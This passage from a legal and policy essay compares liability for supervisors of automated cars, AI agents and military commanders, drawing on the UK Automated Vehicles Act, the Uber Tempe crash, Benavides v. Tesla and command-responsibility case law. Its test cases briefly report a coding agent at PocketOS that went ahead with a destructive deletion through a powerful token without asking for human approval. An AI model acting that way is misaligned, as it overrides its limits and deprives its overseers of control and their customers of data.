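Suppose a woman commutes by motorway in an authorised car. The Act does not specify how long the transition period lasts, so the one minute used here is invented.

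| Time | Event | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 8.00 | She drives onto the motorway | She does, as the driver |
| 8.05 | She switches on the feature and starts a film on the built-in screen | The authorised entity, while she keeps a driver's other duties |
| 8.20 | The car breaks the speed limit | The authorised entity, for a traffic infraction |
| 8.30 | Fog comes down and the car issues a transition demand | The authorised entity, while the period runs |
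| 8.31 | The period ends, the car alerts her again and she does nothing | She does, unless the car fails to deal safely with the situation |
| 8.32 | The car crashes | It depends on the cause |

The user-in-charge would have been immune if the car had crashed at 8.30, while the period was running, but by 8.32 she has lost that immunity. If the car has slowed to a stop in its lane, as its authorisation required, and a lorry runs into it, the UK government considers her responsible for the consequences of not taking over. Section 49 is slightly more favourable to her, since it does not attribute to her anything the vehicle did that she did not bring about. A court would probably judge her as a driver who sat at the wheel and did nothing.

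If the car instead swerved into a van on the hard shoulder, in breach of the rule about coping safely, she would regain her immunity and the entity would be responsible. The entity would also be responsible if the car never detected the fog and drove into it at full speed, because the car would not have issued a demand and the Act did not require her to be watching the road.

### France and Alabama

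France adopted a similar rule in 2021. A driver is not criminally liable for offences resulting from the vehicle's manoeuvres while an automated system has "dynamic control", which covers steering, speed, watching the road and reacting to events, as long as he delegated the driving in line with the system's conditions of use. He must always be able to respond to a request to take over, and he becomes liable again when he takes over or fails to do so within the transition period. The system must alert him when it is able to drive, warn him when it no longer can or predicts that it soon won't be able to, and carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if he does not respond.

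France goes further than Britain against the manufacturer, which can be guilty of unintentionally killing or injuring someone if its system had dynamic control at the time. But a court must find that the manufacturer was at fault, and a fatal software error may not result from anyone's carelessness. British regulators can suspend an authorisation without finding fault.

Alabama's rule on remote truck drivers treats a human as the operator even when nobody is in the vehicle, including for charges under the state's criminal code. Carson also reports that no state law on autonomous vehicles had exempted occupants from liability for traffic offences, even in fully autonomous vehicles. Alabama holds the individual at the remote controls responsible, whereas Britain would make a licensed company responsible for detecting problems on a driverless journey. An employee who watches British vehicles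 from an office could not be a user-in-charge, because she is not in any of them, so she would have neither the immunity nor the duties of that status.

### What is in force at the end of 2026

Nobody in Britain can yet be a user-in-charge. In June 2026 the provisions on authorisation, the user-in-charge and the new driving offences had no start date. The Act also bars the government from authorising any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the minister responsible, Lightwood (2026), told Parliament that he would put the statement before it in 2027.

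A few parts of the Act already apply. Since 1 January 2026 the offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software. Most of Part 5, which creates permits for automated taxi and bus services, came into force on 15 May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" to market vehicles that the government has not listed or authorised.

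The new permits have been little used. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September under the older private-hire rules. These require a licensed driver who sits at the wheel, stays ready to intervene and remains legally responsible even while the software drives. By then, no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee reported in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that no city in Europe had a fully autonomous passenger service.

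The rules for handing back control are among the least developed. The UK government acknowledges in its consultation *Automated Vehicles* that the draft safety principles leave them out, and it has asked for evidence on how safely people can resume driving. So the part of the scheme that matters most for a supervisor exists only as a list of aims in section 7.

### Classifying AI agents by autonomy

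Some writers want to use the British model for software. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents. An agent's level depends on its range of tasks, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside systems it can reach. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and the user is mostly liable. At level 5, it plans and acts with minimal human involvement, and more of the liability falls on the "developers", who include both the firm that trains the model and the firm that builds it into an agent. The brief is less clear about level 3, where responsibility starts to move away from the user in the summary but stays with the user later in the text.

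The proposal is attractive because it would place liability on people who can prevent harm. It might also encourage developers to build approval steps and emergency stops, since an agent with working controls would sit at a lower level and expose them to less liability. But users could respond by choosing the most autonomous agent available and supervising it as little as possible. Interface acknowledges this danger and would keep users responsible for deciding carefully whether to use an agent and which one. The British offence of switching on a vehicle in an obviously dangerous state rests on the same idea.

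The Automated Vehicles Act sets a threshold for liability, rather than moving it gradually away from the user as the brief describes. If a feature has passed the test and is switched on, the user has immunity for the driving; otherwise she is the driver. A sliding scale would bring back the intermediate status that Parliament rejected, because the user of a level 3 agent would be partly responsible for something that mostly runs itself. It would also give little guidance on who is liable at a particular moment, whereas under the Act liability can differ between 8.30 and 8.31.

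Interface concedes that the analogy is weakest on authorisation, since no public body approves AI agents before people use them. The immunity depends on such approval. A motorist may watch a film because the government has determined that the car can drive without her, whereas the user of an AI agent has only the seller's assurance that it can work unsupervised.

### Authorisation, domain and demand for a software agent

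To fill that gap, a regulator would have to test a particular agent on a particular kind of work, perhaps against the standard of a careful and competent bookkeeper or programmer. The regulator would also have to name a company that answers for the agent's conduct. The deployer is the obvious choice because it selects the model and sets the tools and standing instructions. Approvals would be difficult to keep current because a deployer can replace the entire model inside an agent overnight. Even for cars, the government has not yet decided when a software change should require a new authorisation.

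A car's authorisation limits it to certain places and conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. The equivalent for an agent would be a list of the systems it may enter, the commands it may give and the money it may spend. Software has an advantage here because access permissions can enforce the list, whatever the agent concludes about its task. An agent without the right credentials cannot enter the production database, whereas a car has to detect for itself when the fog is too thick.

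The closest thing to a transition demand is a pause in which the agent asks a human to decide. Section 7 translates fairly well to this case, where the supervisor must notice the request and have time to understand it, the agent must do nothing harmful while it waits, and the result must be safe if nobody answers. Software can often meet the last condition more easily than a car can, since an agent that is tidying files can stop at any point, while a car at motorway speed needs a safe place to stop. Agents that trade shares or defend a network against attack are more like the car, because stopping can itself cause harm.

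An ordinary request for approval is narrower than a transition demand, because the human approves one step and the agent then carries on. A deployer could easily send constant requests and argue that each one moved responsibility to the supervisor. The British rule addresses this problem by ending the user's immunity only if the transition demand complied with the authorisation requirements, including enough time to prepare and take over.

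All of this fails if the agent does not recognise that it needs help, because it then sends no request. This is most likely when the agent is confidently wrong. The Act leaves legal responsibility with the authorised entity, which gives that company a strong reason to improve detection but does not help someone the car has already hit. Prevention has to come from safeguards that do not depend on the agent's judgment, such as restricted permissions, a separate program that blocks certain commands, or a delay before a deletion becomes permanent.

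### The two test cases

Nobody had authorised the coding agent at PocketOS, so on a strict analogy whoever started it was the driver and had no immunity. If the agent had been authorised for work in a staging environment, the person who started it would be immune, and Cursor's maker would answer as the authorised entity, because the agent went ahead without issuing a transition demand. The credential mismatch it met was a good moment for one. PocketOS would not lose that protection by leaving a powerful token in a file, because carelessness is not deliberate interference. The offence of use in a dangerous state fits better, but it requires a danger that would have been obvious to a careful user when the agent started, and PocketOS denies that it had any warning of what the token could do. On the model of the 2018 Act, an insurer would meanwhile have compensated the car rental businesses.

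If the employee's forty agents are safe only because she checks them, they fail the self-driving test and she is the driver of all forty, which no traffic law would provide for. If they are safe without her, the company that runs them resembles a licensed operator and has the duty to detect and deal with problems, while the firm that sold them resembles the authorised entity. If the company had no licence and nobody was really able to take control, it would itself be committing the offence of causing or permitting unsupervised use.

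Her approval of the harmful action does not necessarily make her responsible. Thirty seconds for each request, with others waiting, is unlikely to count as enough time to prepare and take over, so the request would not have ended her immunity. Her position would be weaker if the request had plainly described the harm and she had approved it without reading it, because a person who takes over must act with reasonable care. Under a rule like Alabama's, she would be the operator of every agent on her screen, however many the company had assigned to her.

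## Supervisors who cannot intervene in time

A British user-in-charge keeps her immunity until she has had time to take over, but few other rules make that allowance. A person can count as the driver of a car, or as the supervisor of an AI agent, even if nobody in her position could have noticed the problem, understood it and acted before the harm occurred. Two fatal crashes in the United States show how the law treats people who had formal control of an automated system and failed to use it. Both were distracted by a phone, so the cases also bear on how far a company may rely on a human to keep watching.

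### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, employed by Uber to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the driver. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

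| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would have stopped the car in time |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer away |

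The system never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It reclassified her several times, each time without using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

When the system finally detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers added this delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to let the operator take control. If the system could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking because of possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

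By the time Uber's system recognised the emergency, even a perfect operator could not have stopped the car in time. Vasquez could have saved Herzberg only by noticing her earlier, without the system's help, or perhaps by swerving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

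The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Its contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency of people to watch a system less carefully when it usually works. Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely watched the videos. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, never received a reprimand, and earned a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

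Visual Expert has criticised the NTSB for focusing on Vasquez in its statement of probable cause and leaving out the company's failings. The criticism is partly fair, because the probable cause is the part of an accident report that most people remember. But the NTSB does not decide who is legally at fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in a claim for damages.

### The prosecution of Vasquez

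The county prosecutor's office in Phoenix had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. In a March 2019 letter, that county's attorney concluded, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Phoenix and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, given the car's speed and the lighting.

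That was the right question to ask about Vasquez's ability to intervene. Police had already partly answered it four days after the crash, when an officer drove the same car slowly towards the site at night and could see a colleague standing at the edge of the road from 637 feet away.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, which questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Because she pleaded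 guilty, no jury decided between this account and the NTSB's.

The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had left her to do it without a second employee and that a crash was bound to happen, and both claims can be true. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, but only Vasquez faced a criminal charge.

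### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this kind of outcome after the part of a car designed to crumple in a collision and protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", people hold the nearest human operator of an automated system responsible for something over which she had little control. She absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers.

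One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had also left them with little practice at this kind of flying.

Vasquez only partly fits the description. She was the nearest human, and only she was prosecuted, even though the NTSB found failings throughout the company. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* treats her prosecution as typical of a tendency to look for responsibility among users of autonomous vehicles and overlook the developers. But she had more control than Elish's term suggests, since 2 to 4 seconds can be enough for someone already watching the road. A better example would be an operator who watched the whole time, could not see Herzberg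 in the dark, and was then expected to take over 1.2 seconds before impact.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike a criminal court, which convicts or acquits each defendant, a civil jury can divide responsibility in percentages, as a federal jury in Miami did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

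McGee settled with the plaintiffs, which left Tesla as the only defendant at trial. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, but allowed others to go to the jury. She also let the plaintiffs ask for punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. As Fortune (2025) reported, she thought a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted in "reckless disregard of human life".

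The trial over Tesla's design was largely about human supervision. The plaintiffs mainly complained that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make sure they paid attention, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains. Bloom's pretrial opinion also mentioned a 2016 video in which, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Such advertising makes it harder for a company to argue later that the driver should have known how much depended on him.

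In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that this share was made up of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

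The percentages would have had a different effect if McGee had been the one suing. According to Marquette's account of the verdict, a driver who is 67% responsible for a crash recovers nothing from the manufacturer in most states. A finding that the company was partly to blame may therefore help an injured bystander but not an injured supervisor.

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She ruled that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

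The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July, argues that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the driver-assistance features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also argues that the verdict penalises innovation, because Tesla might have avoided liability by leaving out driver assistance. The plaintiffs can answer that driver assistance changes how people behave, since a driver without Autopilot has less reason to think he can safely look for his phone at 62 miles per hour.

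The punitive damages look more vulnerable on appeal. In 2025 a Florida appeal court rejected a claim for punitive damages in a similar case, *Tesla v. Banner*, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers not to misuse Autopilot. Florida law also limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied this limit to the full $129 million, so the $200 million award falls within it. The federation would apply it only to Tesla's share, which would limit punitive damages to $127.71 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages in the same way. Tesla would still owe about $170 million after that reduction.

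### How well people monitor machines

The inattention in these two cases was culpable but predictable. The NTSB concluded that humans are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures, and that they get worse as the system becomes more reliable. In one experiment it cites (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. They were supposed to catch any fault the system missed. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. In a second experiment, volunteers whose only task was watching the engines caught nearly all of the failures.

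This suggests that a supervisor's other duties matter a great deal. Besides watching the road, Vasquez had to report unusual events on a tablet, which had previously been the second employee's job. But the experimental sessions were much shorter than a working day, so even a supervisor with no other duties may not perform as well as the volunteers.

*Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites a range of 2 to 26 seconds for drivers of automated vehicles to resume control. The figures come from Eriksson and Stanton (2017), who put 26 people in a driving simulator at 70 miles per hour and asked them to take back control from the car. The median was about four and a half seconds for drivers who had nothing else to do and about six seconds for drivers who had been reading. The requests were not urgent, and people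 would probably react faster in an emergency. Still, the times vary so widely that an average is a poor basis for design. Six seconds' notice would have been too short for about half of the drivers who had been reading.

Supervisors of AI agents more often have to judge whether plausible work is correct, so a recent trial with doctors may be more relevant. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who received correct advice.

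The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from trusting bad advice. Even so, it gives little reason to think that a short course will make a professional reliable at catching an AI's mistakes.

### Blame as an incentive

One objection to sparing supervisors blame is that the fear of it keeps them attentive. Vasquez did not have to start a television show, and McGee could have left his phone on the floor. More operators might take such risks if they knew the company would always be held responsible for a crash. The objection is right about deliberate choices, so a rule should not excuse every distracted supervisor.

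Uber's experience shows how limited this incentive can be. Its operators knew they could lose their jobs for using a phone while operating a car. The company checked the videos only occasionally, but it still caught 18 operators doing this between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The threat may well have deterred others, but it would have worked better if managers had checked the videos more often.

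Attention also drifts involuntarily. The threat of punishment does less to prevent that, and it cannot help someone who never had enough time to intervene. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert the operator when she looks away for several seconds. Such an alert can correct a lapse before it hurts anyone.

Blaming only the supervisor also weakens the company's incentive to make such changes. Vasquez could not reinstate the second operator or switch Volvo's emergency braking back on. The *Benavides* jury divided responsibility more sensibly, placing most of it on the driver but still making Tesla pay for its part. Criminal law has no equally simple way to divide blame, which is a reason for prosecutors to examine the employer's decisions closely before charging an employee.

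### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to define what kind of control would justify holding someone responsible. The best-known account of "meaningful human control", by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that she may be morally responsible for its actions.

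The reasons can be immediate or more general. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that slows and merges correctly at every moment but does not follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. An AI agent can likewise carry out each step competently but fail to do what its user wanted.

Uber's car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had a reason to avoid hitting a woman crossing the road, and the car did not respond to that reason. The tracing condition is harder to assess. Vasquez had received several weeks of training, and the NTSB found that she understood the system, so the car's actions could nominally be traced to her. But Calvert and colleagues say that the chain of control should lead to people who are capable as well as knowledgeable, and that these could include designers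 and control-room staff. The people at Uber who decided how the car would brake may have had more meaningful control over the crash than Vasquez did.

The account helps distinguish real control from a job title, but courts do not apply it. It also omits how much time a supervisor has to intervene. A supervisor might understand an agent thoroughly and still have only thirty seconds to decide whether to let it proceed.

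### Thirty seconds for each request

The employee with forty agents receives 120 requests for approval an hour. Suppose that a proper review takes two minutes, because she has to read the request, find out why the agent made it and check what it would affect. She can then review 30 requests an hour, and she approves the other 90 without reviewing them. If she divides her time equally instead, she has thirty seconds for each request, which is too short for a proper review. To review every request properly, the company would need four employees or would have to cut the number of agents to ten.

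These figures are averages, and real requests vary. If software could rank the requests by risk, she might spend her two minutes on the dangerous ones and approve the trivial ones at a glance. But if the harmful request looks like the others, it has only a one-in-four chance of getting a sound review.

Because the agents wait for her approval, she could also refuse to hurry, spending two minutes on each request and letting the queue grow. This gives her more control than Vasquez had, because a car does not stop while its operator thinks. But working at that pace would reduce the agents' output by three quarters. Whether she can do it depends on whether her employer would allow it, which is a question about her authority and has little to do with the software.

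Baum and colleagues think approving individual steps is the wrong way to supervise an agent. They imagine an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. Its owner gains little if she has to approve each reply, but she may find harm too late if she only looks for patterns afterwards. They propose that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask her, then inspect the results and improve the rules. She would be morally answerable for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

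This approach assigns responsibility at a point when there is time to think. It also depends on someone foreseeing when the agent should ask, and Baum and colleagues accept that it could create an illusion of control. In the constructed case, the answerable person would be whoever at the company wrote the agents' rules and decided how many agents there would be, rather than the employee, who did neither.

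### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties, though only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used to select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or mark exams. Article 14 requires the "provider", which for an AI agent is usually the company that builds it and puts it on the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

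Article 26 requires the company that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk.

An employee who can press a stop button but would lose her job for slowing the work arguably lacks the required authority, and one who receives four times as many requests as she can review arguably lacks the required support. But the Act sets no maximum workload, and no court has yet decided what Article 26 requires. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI, but awareness may not be enough. The doctors in Pakistan had received training on AI and still did worse when its advice was wrong.

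Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

The Act does not make an overseer personally liable. Its duties fall on the provider and the deployer, which face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking them. An individual who uses a high-risk system in her own business can be a deployer, and is then responsible as one even if she also oversees the system. Employees remain subject to national law, including negligence and criminal law.

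Compliance with Article 26 could make an employee easier to blame. If the company can produce records of her training and a document giving her authority to stop the system, it has good evidence that she was in control. To counter it, she would need evidence of how many requests she received and what happened when she tried to slow down.

### The two test cases

A person watching the screen at PocketOS would have had nine seconds at most to notice the deletion command, realise that it was not part of the routine task and stop the agent. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed longer than that just to take hold of the steering wheel when prompted. The supervisor, if there was one, had formal control of the agent but almost no ability to intervene once it had started to act. People had a better chance to prevent the loss earlier, when they decided which tokens the agent could reach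 and where to keep the backups. The AI Act's oversight duties would not have applied even if they had been in force, because ordinary programming is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The employee with forty agents did have an opportunity to intervene, since the harmful action waited for her approval. How much of an opportunity depends on how clearly the request showed the danger. If it plainly said that the agent was about to delete a customer's records, she could have caught it in a few seconds and would have little excuse for approving it. If she needed two minutes to discover the danger, she could have found it only by leaving other requests to wait or approving them unread. A prosecutor following the reasoning in Vasquez's case could still argue that checking requests was her one job. A civil jury that followed *Benavides* could hold the company partly responsible for giving her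 four times as much checking as she could do.

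## Effective control in command responsibility

Vasquez and McGee had to answer for machines they were supposed to be watching, but a military commander may have to answer for people he cannot see, who often decide for themselves how to carry out his orders. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is criminally responsible for his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to do what he could to prevent or punish them. He need not have ordered or wanted the crimes. But he must have had "effective control" over the people who committed them, and courts have spent decades working out what that means.

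### Yamashita

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines during the last year of the Second World War. An American military commission tried him for atrocities committed by his troops. The prosecution charged that he had failed in his duty to control his troops and so permitted their crimes. It did not allege that he had ordered any of them. It listed 123 items, beginning with a plan to exterminate much of the civilian population of Batangas Province, in which soldiers mistreated and killed more than 25,000 people. The commission sentenced Yamashita to death on 7 December 1945, according to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*.

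The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Yamashita's petition in February 1946, and he was hanged later that month. Chief Justice Stone reasoned that the law of war relies on commanders to protect civilians and prisoners, and would largely fail if commanders could neglect reasonable precautions without punishment. Yamashita therefore had a duty to protect them with whatever suitable means he had. The court did not consider whether he had done so, because it regarded that as a question for the commission's officers.

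In his dissent, extracted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *United States, In re Yamashita*, Justice Murphy complains that American forces did everything possible to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his troops, then convicted him of lacking that control. The commission had noted the speed of the American advance and the poor state of Yamashita's army, but still found that he had done less than the circumstances required. The Supreme Court did not weigh the evidence, so its opinion confirms that a commander has a duty but does not establish how much control Yamashita still had.

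### Rank and ability

Tribunals in Tokyo and Nuremberg also tried commanders over their troops' crimes in the late 1940s, but international courts did not take up the doctrine again until the 1990s. The United Nations set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in 1993. The tribunal tried four men over the killing and torture of Bosnian Serb prisoners at the Čelebići camp in 1992. One of them, Zejnil Delalić, had coordinated Bosnian forces in the area and later commanded a tactical group there. The trial judges acquitted him because he did not have command and control over the camp or its guards.

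The prosecution argued on appeal that his influence should be enough. The appeal judges disagreed and upheld the acquittal in the ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Čelebići Case* (2001). They defined effective control as the "material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct". Substantial influence that falls short of that ability does not meet this standard, according to IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence*, an entry in the case-law database kept by the ICTY's successor.

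Another defendant, Zdravko Mucić, argued that nobody had formally appointed him to command the camp. The judges convicted him anyway because he ran it in practice.

A court may still presume that an officer with legal authority over his troops also has effective control over them, unless something suggests otherwise. But the prosecution must ultimately prove that control beyond reasonable doubt. IRMCT's *Superior responsibility* gives the example of Vidoje Blagojević, who had legal authority over every member of his brigade. The judges found that he did not have effective control over one of them, Momir Nikolić.

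A person can have great influence over soldiers without having effective control over them. Dario Kordić was a leading Bosnian Croat politician who had "tremendous influence and power" and sometimes issued military orders, according to a judgment excerpted by the Case Matrix Network, an online library of international criminal law. The court held that he was not the soldiers' superior because he could neither prevent nor punish their crimes. It convicted him on other grounds, which shows that a person who escapes command responsibility may still be liable for his own acts.

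A commander can also use a group of fighters without controlling it. Enver Hadžihasanović commanded a Bosnian army corps that fought alongside a detachment of foreign volunteers, the El Mujahedin. The trial judges said that nothing had forced the corps to use the detachment, and that its commanders accepted the consequences by doing so. The appeal judges replied that benefiting from a group does not prove control over it. They also said that a court cannot establish control "by process of elimination", so the fact that nobody else seemed to control the detachment did not prove that the corps did. A group can therefore commit crimes for which no superior is responsible.

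The International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court created by the Rome Statute of 1998, uses much the same definition of control. Its trial judgment in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, ICC (2016), lists signs of control that judges may look for, including the power to issue orders and see that troops follow them, to promote or discipline people, to send forces into battle and withdraw them, and to control money and weapons. Disobedience and a badly functioning chain of command suggest that control was missing. A commander can have control even if he shares it with others, and however many ranks separate him from the soldier who committed the crime.

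In an appeal judgment excerpted by the Case Matrix Network, the ICTY said that a commander may have effective control even without the ability to prevent a crime. For example, a commander who learns of a massacre only after it has ended may still be able to arrest the killers.

### What the superior knew

A commander who knows about the crimes meets every version of the knowledge requirement. Under the ICTY's statute, a commander also meets it if he "had reason to know". Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander also meets it if he "should have known", but other superiors, such as a mayor or a company director, must have known or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated the crimes.

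Suppose soldiers are beating prisoners. Their superior may have a report of the beatings on his desk that he has not read, or he may have no report because he never asked for one.

| Standard | Report unread on his desk | No report because he never asked |
|---|---|---|
| Had reason to know (ICTY) | Enough, since he had the information | Not enough |
| Should have known (ICC, military commanders) | Enough | Can be enough |
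| Consciously disregarded (ICC, other superiors) | Enough only if he deliberately ignored it | Not enough |

The Čelebići appeal judges explained that a commander may have reason to know of his soldiers' crimes without information about a particular crime, for example if he has heard that some of them are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. But he is not liable merely because he failed to seek information. The Hadžihasanović appeal judges added that a commander who fails to punish one crime does not automatically have reason to expect the next, though his failure may help show that he had information alarming enough to require an inquiry.

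"Should have known" is stricter, because it can make a commander liable for not setting up a way to learn what his troops were doing. According to Just Security, the ICC's trial judges did not have to apply this standard to Bemba because they convicted him on the basis of actual knowledge. Judges can infer actual knowledge from circumstances only if no other conclusion is reasonable. The commander need not have known the soldiers' names or every detail of their crimes.

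The rule is gentler for civilian superiors because they may know little about what their subordinates do outside work, whereas an army officer is supposed to receive regular reports and maintain discipline. Article 28 also limits a civilian superior's responsibility to crimes connected with activities under his effective responsibility and control.

### Necessary and reasonable measures

A commander must take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within his power. In the ICC trial judgment, a measure is necessary if it is appropriate for fulfilling his duty, and reasonable if it falls within his material power. A commander who has taken all such measures is not liable, even if the crimes still happen or the culprits escape punishment.

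Most of what a commander can do to prevent crimes happens in advance. Miller's *Command Responsibility* lists rules of engagement, limits on where and when an operation may take place, and a requirement that more senior officers approve attacks likely to harm many civilians. The ICC's trial judges also list training soldiers, issuing specific orders against crimes, postponing an operation and removing violent soldiers.

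Once a crime has occurred, the commander must have it investigated and either punish those responsible or refer the case to someone who can. If he lacks the legal power to punish, he must use whatever power he has, for example by sending the evidence to a prosecutor. Punishing a crime later does not make up for failing to prevent it.

A commander can meet the duty without responding perfectly. After soldiers committed crimes at a furniture salon used as a detention site, Hadžihasanović's side reported them to the local civilian prosecutor, and a military disciplinary body imposed sanctions. A military prosecutor would probably have been the better choice, but the appeal judges considered the response sufficient and did not hold Hadžihasanović responsible for any failure by the civilian prosecutor.

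### Whether the failure must contribute to the crime

Article 28 makes a commander responsible for crimes committed "as a result of" his failure to exercise proper control. The ICTY's statute did not contain this phrase, and the tribunal's judges did not require the prosecution to prove causation. Lawyers disagree about how much the phrase adds.

In a separate opinion in the Bemba case, Judge Steiner (2016) concluded that Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires a link between the commander's failure and the crimes, while noting that Amnesty International had read the article differently. In the trial judgment, the judges held that the prosecution need not prove the crimes would not have happened "but for" the failure, although such proof would clearly be sufficient. They did not say what minimum link the law requires. Guilfoyle (2016) points out that they also did not discuss an earlier ruling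 in the same case that the failure need only have increased the risk of the crimes.

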